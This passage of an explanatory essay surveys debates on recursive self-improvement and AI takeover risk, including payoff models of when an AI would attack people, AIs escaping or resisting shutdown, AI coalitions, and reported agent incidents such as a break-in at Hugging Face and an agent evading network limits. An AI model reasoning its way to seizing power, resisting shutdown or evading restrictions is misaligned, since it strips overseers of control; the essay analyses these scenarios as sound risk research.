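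These figures come from different people, and the trial tested older AI, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. But they show why lines of code are a bad measure of progress. An engineer who can produce eight times as much code still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

Google's demonstration of its Antigravity software in May 2026 raises the same problem. The company said a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and four colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the prompt or the finished code. Google also hadn't reported whether the agents copied from the many simple operating systems already online. Even so, Kapoor and his colleagues counted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for a very long time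 without getting stuck.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies adopt their own products quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"), Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. In a little over a year, Anthropic's programmers went through the kind of reorganisation that took factory owners decades.

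Writing code is only part of research, which also requires deciding which experiments to run. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its own staff, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually devote scarce chips to something useless, but this figure doesn't measure how much OpenAI's research benefited.

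Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether all this is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Unlike the simple model, theirs doesn't assume that AI does all the research. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. If *r* is 1, the next doubling will take longer unless those 4.5 points double the research effort, which means each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

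The recent gain has been smaller. AI gave programmers little or no measurable help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. If Anthropic's staff are right that they now work four times as fast, research productivity has risen by about 9% for each of the 16 points gained since then. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. If nothing else helped, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, as in the row for *r* = 0.7.

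The conclusion depends heavily on rough numbers. If the true gain was twofold, as the most optimistic answers in METR's survey suggest, the figure falls to about 4% a point. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent return would be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

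Their calculation is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by 2026, and even weaker evidence about 2028. Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration". In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily cause an explosion, because it might still need more chips, or each improvement might be harder than the last.

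An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose AI gets very good at making programs run faster but can't find better ways to collect training data. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down once data became the bottleneck. It would speed up again only if AI learned to improve data collection too.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI is easier to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, than on tasks that need judgement. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in these abilities in the near future than in everything the economy needs. An AI company's software could then improve very quickly while the executives in the survey still see little change.

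### Do slow firms protect us from fast laboratories?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 guide that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it. If so, slow adoption would give society many chances to intervene. This argument is convincing for unemployment, because an AI that no firm uses can't replace any workers. Slow adoption would also mean that people don't come to depend on AI for food, medicine and government as soon as a laboratory makes a breakthrough.

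The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is much less convincing for the dangers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had to adopt the system, and one of the two models involved was never meant for release. Narayanan and Kapoor could call the test a deployment because the agents reached the internet, but that would mean a laboratory can deploy a dangerous system by accident within days. The decades that ordinary firms take to adapt would then offer no protection.

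Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for slow economic change is therefore separate from their case about misuse, which depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Breaking into a computer system is also the kind of task that a narrow acceleration would speed up, because a program can check at once whether the attack worked.

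The AI Futures Project lists AI companies, governments and armed forces as the users that matter most. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and in one survey 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. These figures don't show that officials had handed over important decisions. But an AI could gain a lot of influence through a few powerful users while most firms barely changed.

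AI laboratories still depend on the slower outside world for chips and electricity. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading AI company will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers, but those workers will need both. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help its owners get past such obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy. But the company would have to build the superintelligence before running short of chips, and whether it could do so depends on the value of *r* and the need for experiments.

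## Why might powerful AIs trade with people instead of seizing power?

An AI might get more from working and trading with people than from fighting them, even if it is more intelligent than we are and doesn't share our values. Barnett's optimism rests largely on this possibility. He summarised the argument in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2020.

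### How AIs might join society

Barnett argues that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. One country, firm or person rarely holds more than 80% of the power or wealth in any field. He expects power to be similarly spread among AIs, because rival companies will train different systems, and even identical systems will diverge with further training.

AIs with their own goals would therefore need another way to achieve them. Early AIs would have owners who could alter or delete them, so they would have good reason to seek freedom, either by escaping or by asking for it. Barnett expects them to campaign for legal rights.

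An AI with rights could get a job, save its wages and spend them on its aims. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024), Barnett imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a person, theft or fraud might get it locked up or switched off, and it would then make no paperclips. If it could own property, buying a factory would be a better way to make them than crime.

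Rich AIs would also have property to lose. Barnett thinks they would want the law to protect it from other AIs, and that robbing people would set a worrying precedent, because every AI will be obsolete one day and could then be robbed too. He points out that stable societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would realise that they might be next.

He compares AIs with genetically enhanced humans, who might be much cleverer than the rest of us but would probably pursue careers rather than a revolution. The comparison shows that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone a motive to overthrow the government. But enhanced humans would have reasons for restraint that an AI might lack, because they would grow up in human families, need the same food and air as their neighbours, and be unable to copy themselves.

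In an outline of his argument, Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic, violent AI takeover within 50 years at maybe 10%, and thought it might be much higher in the very long run. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is close to Barnett's 50-year figure, although people usually count the two on opposite sides of the debate.

### When would an attack be worthwhile?

Like the theorem-proving AI, any AI that considers a takeover can compare what it expects from attacking with what it expects from cooperating. Let *p* be its chance of winning, and let *W*, *L* and *C* be the values it places on winning, losing and cooperating. It does better to attack if

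*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*,

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*). In this table, winning is always worth 100.

| Situation | *C* | *L* | The AI attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation pays well | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Cooperation pays badly | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Cooperation pays badly and losing is terrible | 5 | −100 | 52.5% |
| The AI expects deletion whatever it does | 0 | 0 | 0% |

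Barnett's proposal amounts to raising *C*. An AI that can earn a good living has more to lose from a failed revolt.

This works only if *W* isn't too large. If the AI wants to turn the whole galaxy into paperclips, winning might be worth 1,000,000 to it. With *C* still at 60, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above 0.006%. When *L* is 0, the threshold is *C* / *W*, so it depends on how much of its ambition the AI can achieve peacefully. If that is only a tiny fraction, the AI could have reason to attack even if it were already the richest owner on Earth.

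Diminishing returns would make an AI less inclined to gamble on seizing power. Most people would refuse to bet all they own on a coin toss, even if winning tripled their money, because the first million matters more to them than the third. If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, the threshold in the galaxy example would rise from 0.006% to about 0.8%, which is still very low. An AI that was almost content with a modest fortune would be far safer. If cooperation were worth 99 to it, victory 100 and defeat 0, it would need a better than 99% chance of winning to prefer seizing power.

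Carlsmith has since developed a framework for power-seeking that includes these quantities and adds the AI's attitude to what it would have to do to gain power. If it dislikes lying and killing enough to subtract 50 from the value of attacking, the 5% threshold in the second row rises to 55%. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for catastrophe relies heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and by many routes. In that case the risk of failure hardly matters, and an AI that refuses to lie can look for a plan that doesn't involve lying. But if it has only a few risky routes to power, even fairly crude training against deception and violence might block them.

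An AI at work would repeatedly face the risk of shutdown and the choice of whether to keep cooperating. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at every step and values each future step at 99% of the one before. If its owners have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperation is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 steps' reward. Permanent control is worth 99 steps' reward, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. The AI therefore prefers to fight unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward by doing so.

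Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant deletion, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to justify attacking, even if attacking had no other downside. And if its owners never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to fight. This supports Barnett's proposal, since legal protection could remove much of the threat of shutdown. But the AI in the model earns no more after a takeover than before. An AI that could earn a thousand times as much by seizing everybody's computers would have a reason to fight even if it faced no such threat.

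### What legal rights might change

An AI with its own aims is, under today's law, close to the position in the last row of the table, where the AI expects to be deleted whatever it does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this law would make a conflict more likely.

An AI is the property of the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the courts and police would help the company if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to delete it sooner. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to war. The numbers below are invented, with the AI's payoff first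 in each pair.

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The AI attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people are peaceful, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 if it fights back and 0 if it doesn't.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be enough to prevent conflict, because such a right makes AIs better off mainly by making people worse off, and AIs couldn't trust people to keep honouring it. A grand peace treaty wouldn't work either, because the side wronged by a serious breach wouldn't survive to enforce it.

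They propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do, but see no need to give them the vote. An AI might then supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each such deal leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of billions more makes lasting peace worth much more than a single victory. In the example, if trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

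Rights would also make punishment more useful. Threatening to fine an AI is pointless if it owns nothing and expects to be deleted, but an AI with savings and plans would have something to lose.

However, trade doesn't change the bottom right of the table. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to fight, so peace depends on each side trusting the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the conditions for trust don't exist today, because even developers can't tell what an AI's goals are, and AIs have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break their word. The right to sue would help AIs deal with broken promises, but it wouldn't help people find out what an AI wants.

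### Would AIs keep to the law?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed Barnett's proposal at length in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He argued that wherever the law draws the line, an AI that wants something illegal will look for ways to get it. The paperclip maker can make more paperclips if it owns property, and perhaps even more if it also secretly starts a pandemic, because AIs don't get sick.

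Byrnes imagines an AI that could double its wealth by killing the people it does business with, but would have a 40% chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, the crime would leave it with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth on average, so a ruthless AI would go ahead. The crime would stop being worthwhile if the police caught more than half of such criminals.

Barnett replied that a pandemic would damage the economy and provoke fierce retaliation while people still controlled most of the physical world. He added that when people gain from cheating, societies usually change the rules to remove the advantage. For example, if students use ChatGPT to cheat on essays, schools may make them write essays under supervision.

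Byrnes thinks this underestimates how much human law depends on human psychology. Most people want the approval of those they respect and never seriously consider murdering a business partner. Perhaps 1% of people lack such feelings, and the other 99% can keep that 1% in check. If 99% lacked them, honest judges, police officers and soldiers would be very hard to find. Barnett thinks people learn most of their social rules from their culture, and that AIs with similar problems would adopt similar rules because those rules work.

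The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both of them. The agents seemed to follow norms, but the norms came from other agents, who were breaking the law. An AI could have a very human wish to fit in and still be dangerous if it mostly deals with other AIs.

### Why bargaining can fail

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard political science model of why most disputes end without fighting. Two sides claim the same resources, and war would destroy some of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the original total from fighting. Any deal that gives each side between 40% and 60% is therefore better for both than war. Even if both sides prefer peace, though, they may be unable to agree on terms.

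But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from fighting, and no deal can give them both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs because nobody has ever fought a war like this, it is hard to turn an AI's test scores into odds of victory, and many leaders may assume that AIs will always be docile.

Deals also fail when one side is getting stronger. If the AIs' chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, they will expect 72% from a war, so people will keep at most 28% in any later deal, compared with the 40% they could expect from fighting now. If people care enough about the long run, they may attack while they still can, and AIs that see this coming may attack first. The AIs could promise never to use their future strength, but people would have little reason to believe them.

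Off-switches and AI self-improvement are likely subjects of negotiation, and both are particularly difficult because a concession on either changes who would win a later war. AIs become weaker if they accept an off-switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves.

Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AIs may have no civilians to protect, and their data centres may be located among human civilians.

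He recommends more trade, but also measuring AI's abilities better and capping their growth. Barnett wants faster progress, which would make the problem of shifting power worse. Barnett has acknowledged that a sudden shift is a real problem and a much stronger reason to expect violence than the other arguments he was answering. If AI improves gradually, the two sides can renegotiate as power shifts, but an intelligence explosion might leave them no time.

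### Could people earn a living by trading with AIs?

Trade gives AIs a reason to keep the peace only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better than people at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain from trade if each focuses on what it gives up least to produce.

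Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 10 chips or 10 meals, while a person can make 1 chip or 5 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole chip for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a chip. So the AI and the person both gain from trading at any price between 0.2 and 1 chip per meal. The table shows what each has after an hour if the person sells the AI four meals at half a chip each.

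| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 chips and 4 meals | 8 chips and 4 meals |
| Person | 0.8 chips and 1 meal | 2 chips and 1 meal |

The person may still not earn enough to live on. If he sells everything he makes in a ten-hour day, he gets 25 chips. Suppose an AI could earn 15 chips a day from the land and energy that keep him alive. He can pay 15 chips in rent and have 10 left. If better technology lets the AI earn 100 chips from the same land and energy, he can't afford what he needs to survive, even though the trade would still benefit both him and the AI.

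The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If a company could run another copy whenever it wanted more meals, it wouldn't pay a person more than the copy cost to run.

Barnett thinks people could live on investments and pensions instead of wages, as many retired people already do. Someone who owned the land in the example would collect the 100 chips instead of paying them. A separate problem is that most people might not own enough to live on as the share of income going to human workers fell.

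If people lived on investments instead of wages, AIs would no longer need our work, which is a reason to keep us alive, and they would be richer if they stopped paying us rent. Peace would then depend mostly on whether AIs had to respect our property rights to protect their own.

### Could AIs unite against people?

AIs could protect one another's property without protecting ours. Human legal systems have often protected the property of citizens or colonists while taking other people's land. Byrnes suggests that AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to wipe us out and divide what we owned.

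Barnett doubts that AIs would form a single bloc, because they would have different makers and aims. Even two copies of the same AI might want different things if each cared mainly about itself. In theory, two AIs could merge by committing to a mixture of their aims, but Barnett notes that existing systems can't do this. He expects their ability to coordinate to grow slowly, so people would see the danger and could respond. But he worries that shared grievances might unite AIs against us, which is another reason he wants to give them rights.

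People may not respond in time when AIs team up. The Hugging Face agents teamed up within hours, and OpenAI took days to notice. However, those agents all came from one company, so the episode doesn't show that rival companies' AIs would unite as easily.

Goldstein describes how a larger alliance might develop. AIs could strike together, then pool money for research, then set up a police force to protect themselves and tax one another to pay for it. To make this harder, he suggests building AIs that think very differently. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate.

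Greater intelligence may not make AIs better at getting along. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that they might overcome the cooperation problems people have and then run into harder ones, as adults can stop children fighting but still fight one another. Conflict between AIs makes a united revolt less likely, but people could also die in a war between them. Barnett is also very worried about such a war.

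### Would rights strengthen a hostile AI?

Rights give an AI more to lose, but they also give it money, computers and lawyers. Suppose an AI without rights values defeat at 0, cooperation at 5 and victory at 100, and has a 3% chance of winning. It won't attack, because attacking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5%. If rights raise the value of cooperation to 40, the chance must be above 40%. But if the AI's new wealth raises its chance of winning to 50%, it will attack.

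Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems. They expect that when rights make a difference, it will usually be to make peace more attractive. That is plausible for an AI with modest ambitions, but one that valued victory at 1,000,000 would have a reason to accept its rights, behave well for years and save up for an attack. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computers they need. It raises a similar objection to its own plan, which is that an AI might accept such a contract only because the contract is useful at first.

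A compromise would be to grant AIs rights but keep the power to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could reconcile the two by balancing the rights of people and AIs and by requiring due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so safety measures may not conflict with its rights.

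Any off-switch brings back some of the risk that makes Saklakov's AI fight. But an AI that can be sure of a fair hearing has less to fear, because it can avoid shutdown by obeying the law. The authorities would still need the power to carry out the sentence, perhaps against an AI that had spent years buying computers. Punishing one copy might also achieve little if another copy could carry on its work. *Against Coercion* leaves open how the law should count AIs that can copy themselves.

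Barnett would combine rights for AIs with some controls, and he doesn't think AIs should get every right they ask for. He also points out that rights would cost people little if AIs turned out to share our aims, since the AIs could give us their earnings.

Courts might give AIs some rights without deciding that this would make anyone safer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report critical of AI personhood, Ehrett (2026) expects that American law may eventually recognise some form of it, partly because corporations already have legal rights. The rights AIs gain this way might not be the ones that do most to prevent a war between AIs and humans.

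### When has conquest paid?

Barnett argues that war is wasteful and risky, so even the strong usually do better by compromising. A commenter on his proposal cited historical support, such as the laws protecting religious freedom that allowed people with incompatible beliefs to live together after Europe's wars of religion.

But neither side in those wars could easily eliminate the other. When Europeans had a large military advantage, as they did in much of the Americas and Africa, they often took what they wanted by force. Goldstein's bargaining model can explain the difference. If one side has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the resources at stake, that side can expect to get 98% by fighting, so the weaker side can keep at most about 2% in a peaceful deal.

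Peace on such terms could be extortion. Byrnes imagines an extreme case in which AIs are so strong that they offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. In the model, this deal still counts as better for both sides than war.

Barnett thinks even a bad deal would leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy much larger. He would be satisfied with a comfortable retirement. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2% of it would be twice everything people own today. But the model doesn't guarantee us 2%. Our share shrinks as the AIs' chance of winning a war approaches certainty and as they stand to lose less by fighting.

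Barnett also argues that AIs would have little reason to attack people who had become too weak to threaten them. He asks how often hunter-gatherers get in the way of your goals. They almost never do, but this is partly because farmers and governments have already taken most of their land. Farmers and governments wanted the land whether or not the people living on it were a threat.

Barnett also considers whether AIs might kill us as a side effect, the way people kill wild animals. He thinks we would be safer than animals because we can negotiate and might use technology to keep up with AIs, and that a norm protecting obsolete AIs could protect us too. These are reasons for hope, but being able to negotiate did not always protect hunter-gatherers, and AIs could agree to protect obsolete AIs without including us.

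Goldstein accepts that his model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger, since people don't bargain with ants. If AIs were that much stronger than us, our safety would depend on whether they cared about us at all. Even slight concern might be enough, because they would give up little by sparing the Earth if they could get nearly all the energy and materials they wanted elsewhere in the solar system.

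## Would a slow transition be a safe one?

If AI takes decades to transform society, people will have time to notice what goes wrong and fix it. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes much safer this way, although the first designers couldn't have listed everything that might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this would work for AI, because the failure that matters most would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that people could slowly lose the power to fix anything.

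### One try or many?

In passages that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of superintelligence into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and an "after", when it could do both. People would then survive only if it never tried. Engineers can test their methods only on the weaker AI, but the methods have to work on the stronger one the first time.

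Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slower progress would help much. They imagine somebody trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. It hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod" and then roast their owner.

Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. They would say the same about genetic engineering that made each generation of humans a little cleverer than the last. The enhanced humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but by then people would have had many chances to adjust the programme.

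Even if AIs gain power gradually, there is a first moment at which they could take over. A lot depends on whether the dangerous ones reveal themselves before then. Suppose a takeover attempt by the first generation of capable AIs would have a 1% chance of success, and that the chance doubles with each generation, reaching 64% in the seventh. If some AI in every generation makes an attempt, there is an 86% chance that the first four all fail, which would give people four warnings. If AI advances at the same speed but every AI waits until its odds are better than even, the first attempt comes in the seventh generation and will probably succeed.

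The dragons in the story all wait, then act together. Real AIs may be less patient, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But if developers retrain every AI that misbehaves openly, any dangerous AIs that remain will be those that wait.

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is the history of language models. Models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although OpenAI never discovered one overall solution to alignment. It released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. Some of the improvement was in ability, since GPT-1 could hardly have followed a complicated instruction whatever its aims. But ability doesn't explain why later models are much politer than a lot of the text they learned from.

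Repeated repair works well when people can survive every failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's first repair stopped the agents from communicating for only about a day. People could survive that failure because the agents had little ability to hurt anyone.

Fixing weak systems doesn't fully test a strong one, which may be able to get away with things they couldn't. A bank can learn something about a new cashier from whether his till balances every evening, but much less about what he would do if the vault were open and he knew nobody could catch him. Progress in small steps helps, because what engineers learned about the last model is more likely to apply to the next. But a small gain in ability can sometimes bring a large change in what an AI can get away with.

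Barnett has suggested a way to take those small steps. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and train it to behave better. That AI could then help people check a slightly smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, replied that if this worked, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models. As he recalled the research, such chains had helped with chess puzzles but not with judging ChatGPT's answers. He thought the approach might work if each model were trustworthy and could work out what people would want if they knew more. People would therefore need to align a fairly capable AI before they could start.

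### Did society respond to the warnings of 2026?

Slow progress is useful only if people act on what they learn. In 2024 Barnett predicted that they would, even if nobody in the AI safety movement campaigned for it. He thought societies usually regulate new technologies too much, and he struggled to name one that they clearly regulated too little. Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology as an example.

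Barnett had explained his reasons in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He objected to stories in which humanity ignores every warning. In one, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another AI tries to escape from its data centre with the help of a cult, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable and people became more afraid of losing control of it. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

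The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits Barnett's prediction better than Hobbhahn's story. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got past network restrictions, OpenAI announced another pause, covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

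The companies would not have made these expensive decisions if they had forgotten the summer's incidents. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so we can't assume the next pause will last long enough.

The federal government did less. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that asks the companies to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that checks whether they have fixed the problems found. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026)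 reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on companies. The order did start a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which Congress would have to approve.

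Officials have since met the companies that signed the accord and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the government itself has little capacity to check the companies' work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the federal centre for testing AI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or bury its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

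Barnett was right that people would pay attention, and his forecast about rules on deception still has years to come true. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign, so the accord may also gain some indirect force. The European Union and some American states already have binding AI laws. Barnett's greater fear was that governments would overreact, but in the United States the main federal response to AI agents breaking into real organisations was a page of voluntary commitments.

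### Slow failures

A slow transition might also go wrong without any AI planning a revolt. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how people could get what they measure instead of what they want. Machine learning is best at pursuing targets people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, or an investment firm to increase its customers' wealth on paper. At first, the police would probably prevent some real crimes too. As AIs got better at hitting the target, they might lower the number more easily by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Voters might sense that something was wrong, but they would judge any reform by similar figures.

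Christiano also described a more sudden ending, which could come even after decades of slow change. Training might produce some AIs that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to score well. They would behave well while people could still correct them, and society would come to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail at once. People would be unable to restore control because they would need those same systems to do it.

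Under the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI could cause a catastrophe without seeking influence. As *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises it, many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, build up and make society less able to cope with each of the others, until it collapses and cannot recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a similar account, in which no single system or event is responsible. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after developers have built the AI, for example by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

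Suppose AI does 8 units of damage to institutions each year and people can repair 10, so no damage builds up. If AI starts doing 12 units a year, 2 will be left unrepaired each year, and institutions that can withstand 50 will collapse after 25 years. No single year will look much worse than the one before. But if people notice and raise their repair capacity to 13 units a year, the accumulated damage will begin to shrink.

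*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kasirzadeh leaves out this kind of recovery, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In both scenarios, one problem makes another worse, but hardly anyone successfully fights back. The criticism is fair, because people have often organised against technologies and employers that threatened them. But resistance could also be dangerous. The article predicts serious conflict over AI, possibly before the systems people fear even exist, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money.

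### Why people might be unable to resist

Kulveit and colleagues think resistance could fail because people would have less and less to bargain with. We influence institutions deliberately when we vote, strike or choose what to buy, but we also influence them just by being necessary. An economy, culture or state that badly harms the people it depends on will eventually stop working. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

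**The economy.** For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AIs do the work instead, more of that income will go to the owners of AI, and perhaps to AIs themselves. Managers who insist on checking every decision will lose business to faster rivals. Students will have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI may soon take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people will give firms another reason to use AI.

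**Culture.** Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers would tend to die out. AIs could invent ideas and spread them to one another without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it.

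Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have some reason to look after their people. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped both countries become democracies two generations later. States funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same.

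Using one institution to repair another can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to starve, but people then rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest that governments at least start measuring it, for example by recording AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of workers and capital, and by tracking how many major business decisions AIs make.

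How well people are treated may depend less on their usefulness than the argument implies. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they mostly don't need. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them are their children, whereas AIs would have no family ties to us.

### Can people lose power and still live well?

Barnett accepts that people may lose most of their relative power, but he doesn't think this has to make them worse off. He compares humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as other people grew richer, but they were not necessarily worse off, because the whole economy was growing. Barnett also thinks AIs' gains might count morally, as those other people's gains did.

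People's income can rise even as their share of the economy shrinks, as he hopes. Suppose people receive 60% of an economy of size 100, or 60. If their share falls to 1% while the economy grows to 10,000, they receive 100. Their income has risen by two thirds because the economy grew by a factor of 100 while their share shrank by a factor of 60. If the human share halved every ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to keep human income steady.

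People could lose their share of wealth without anyone stealing from them. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth and AIs with 1. People spend most of what their investments earn, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. AIs invest better and spend less, so their wealth grows by 10% a year.

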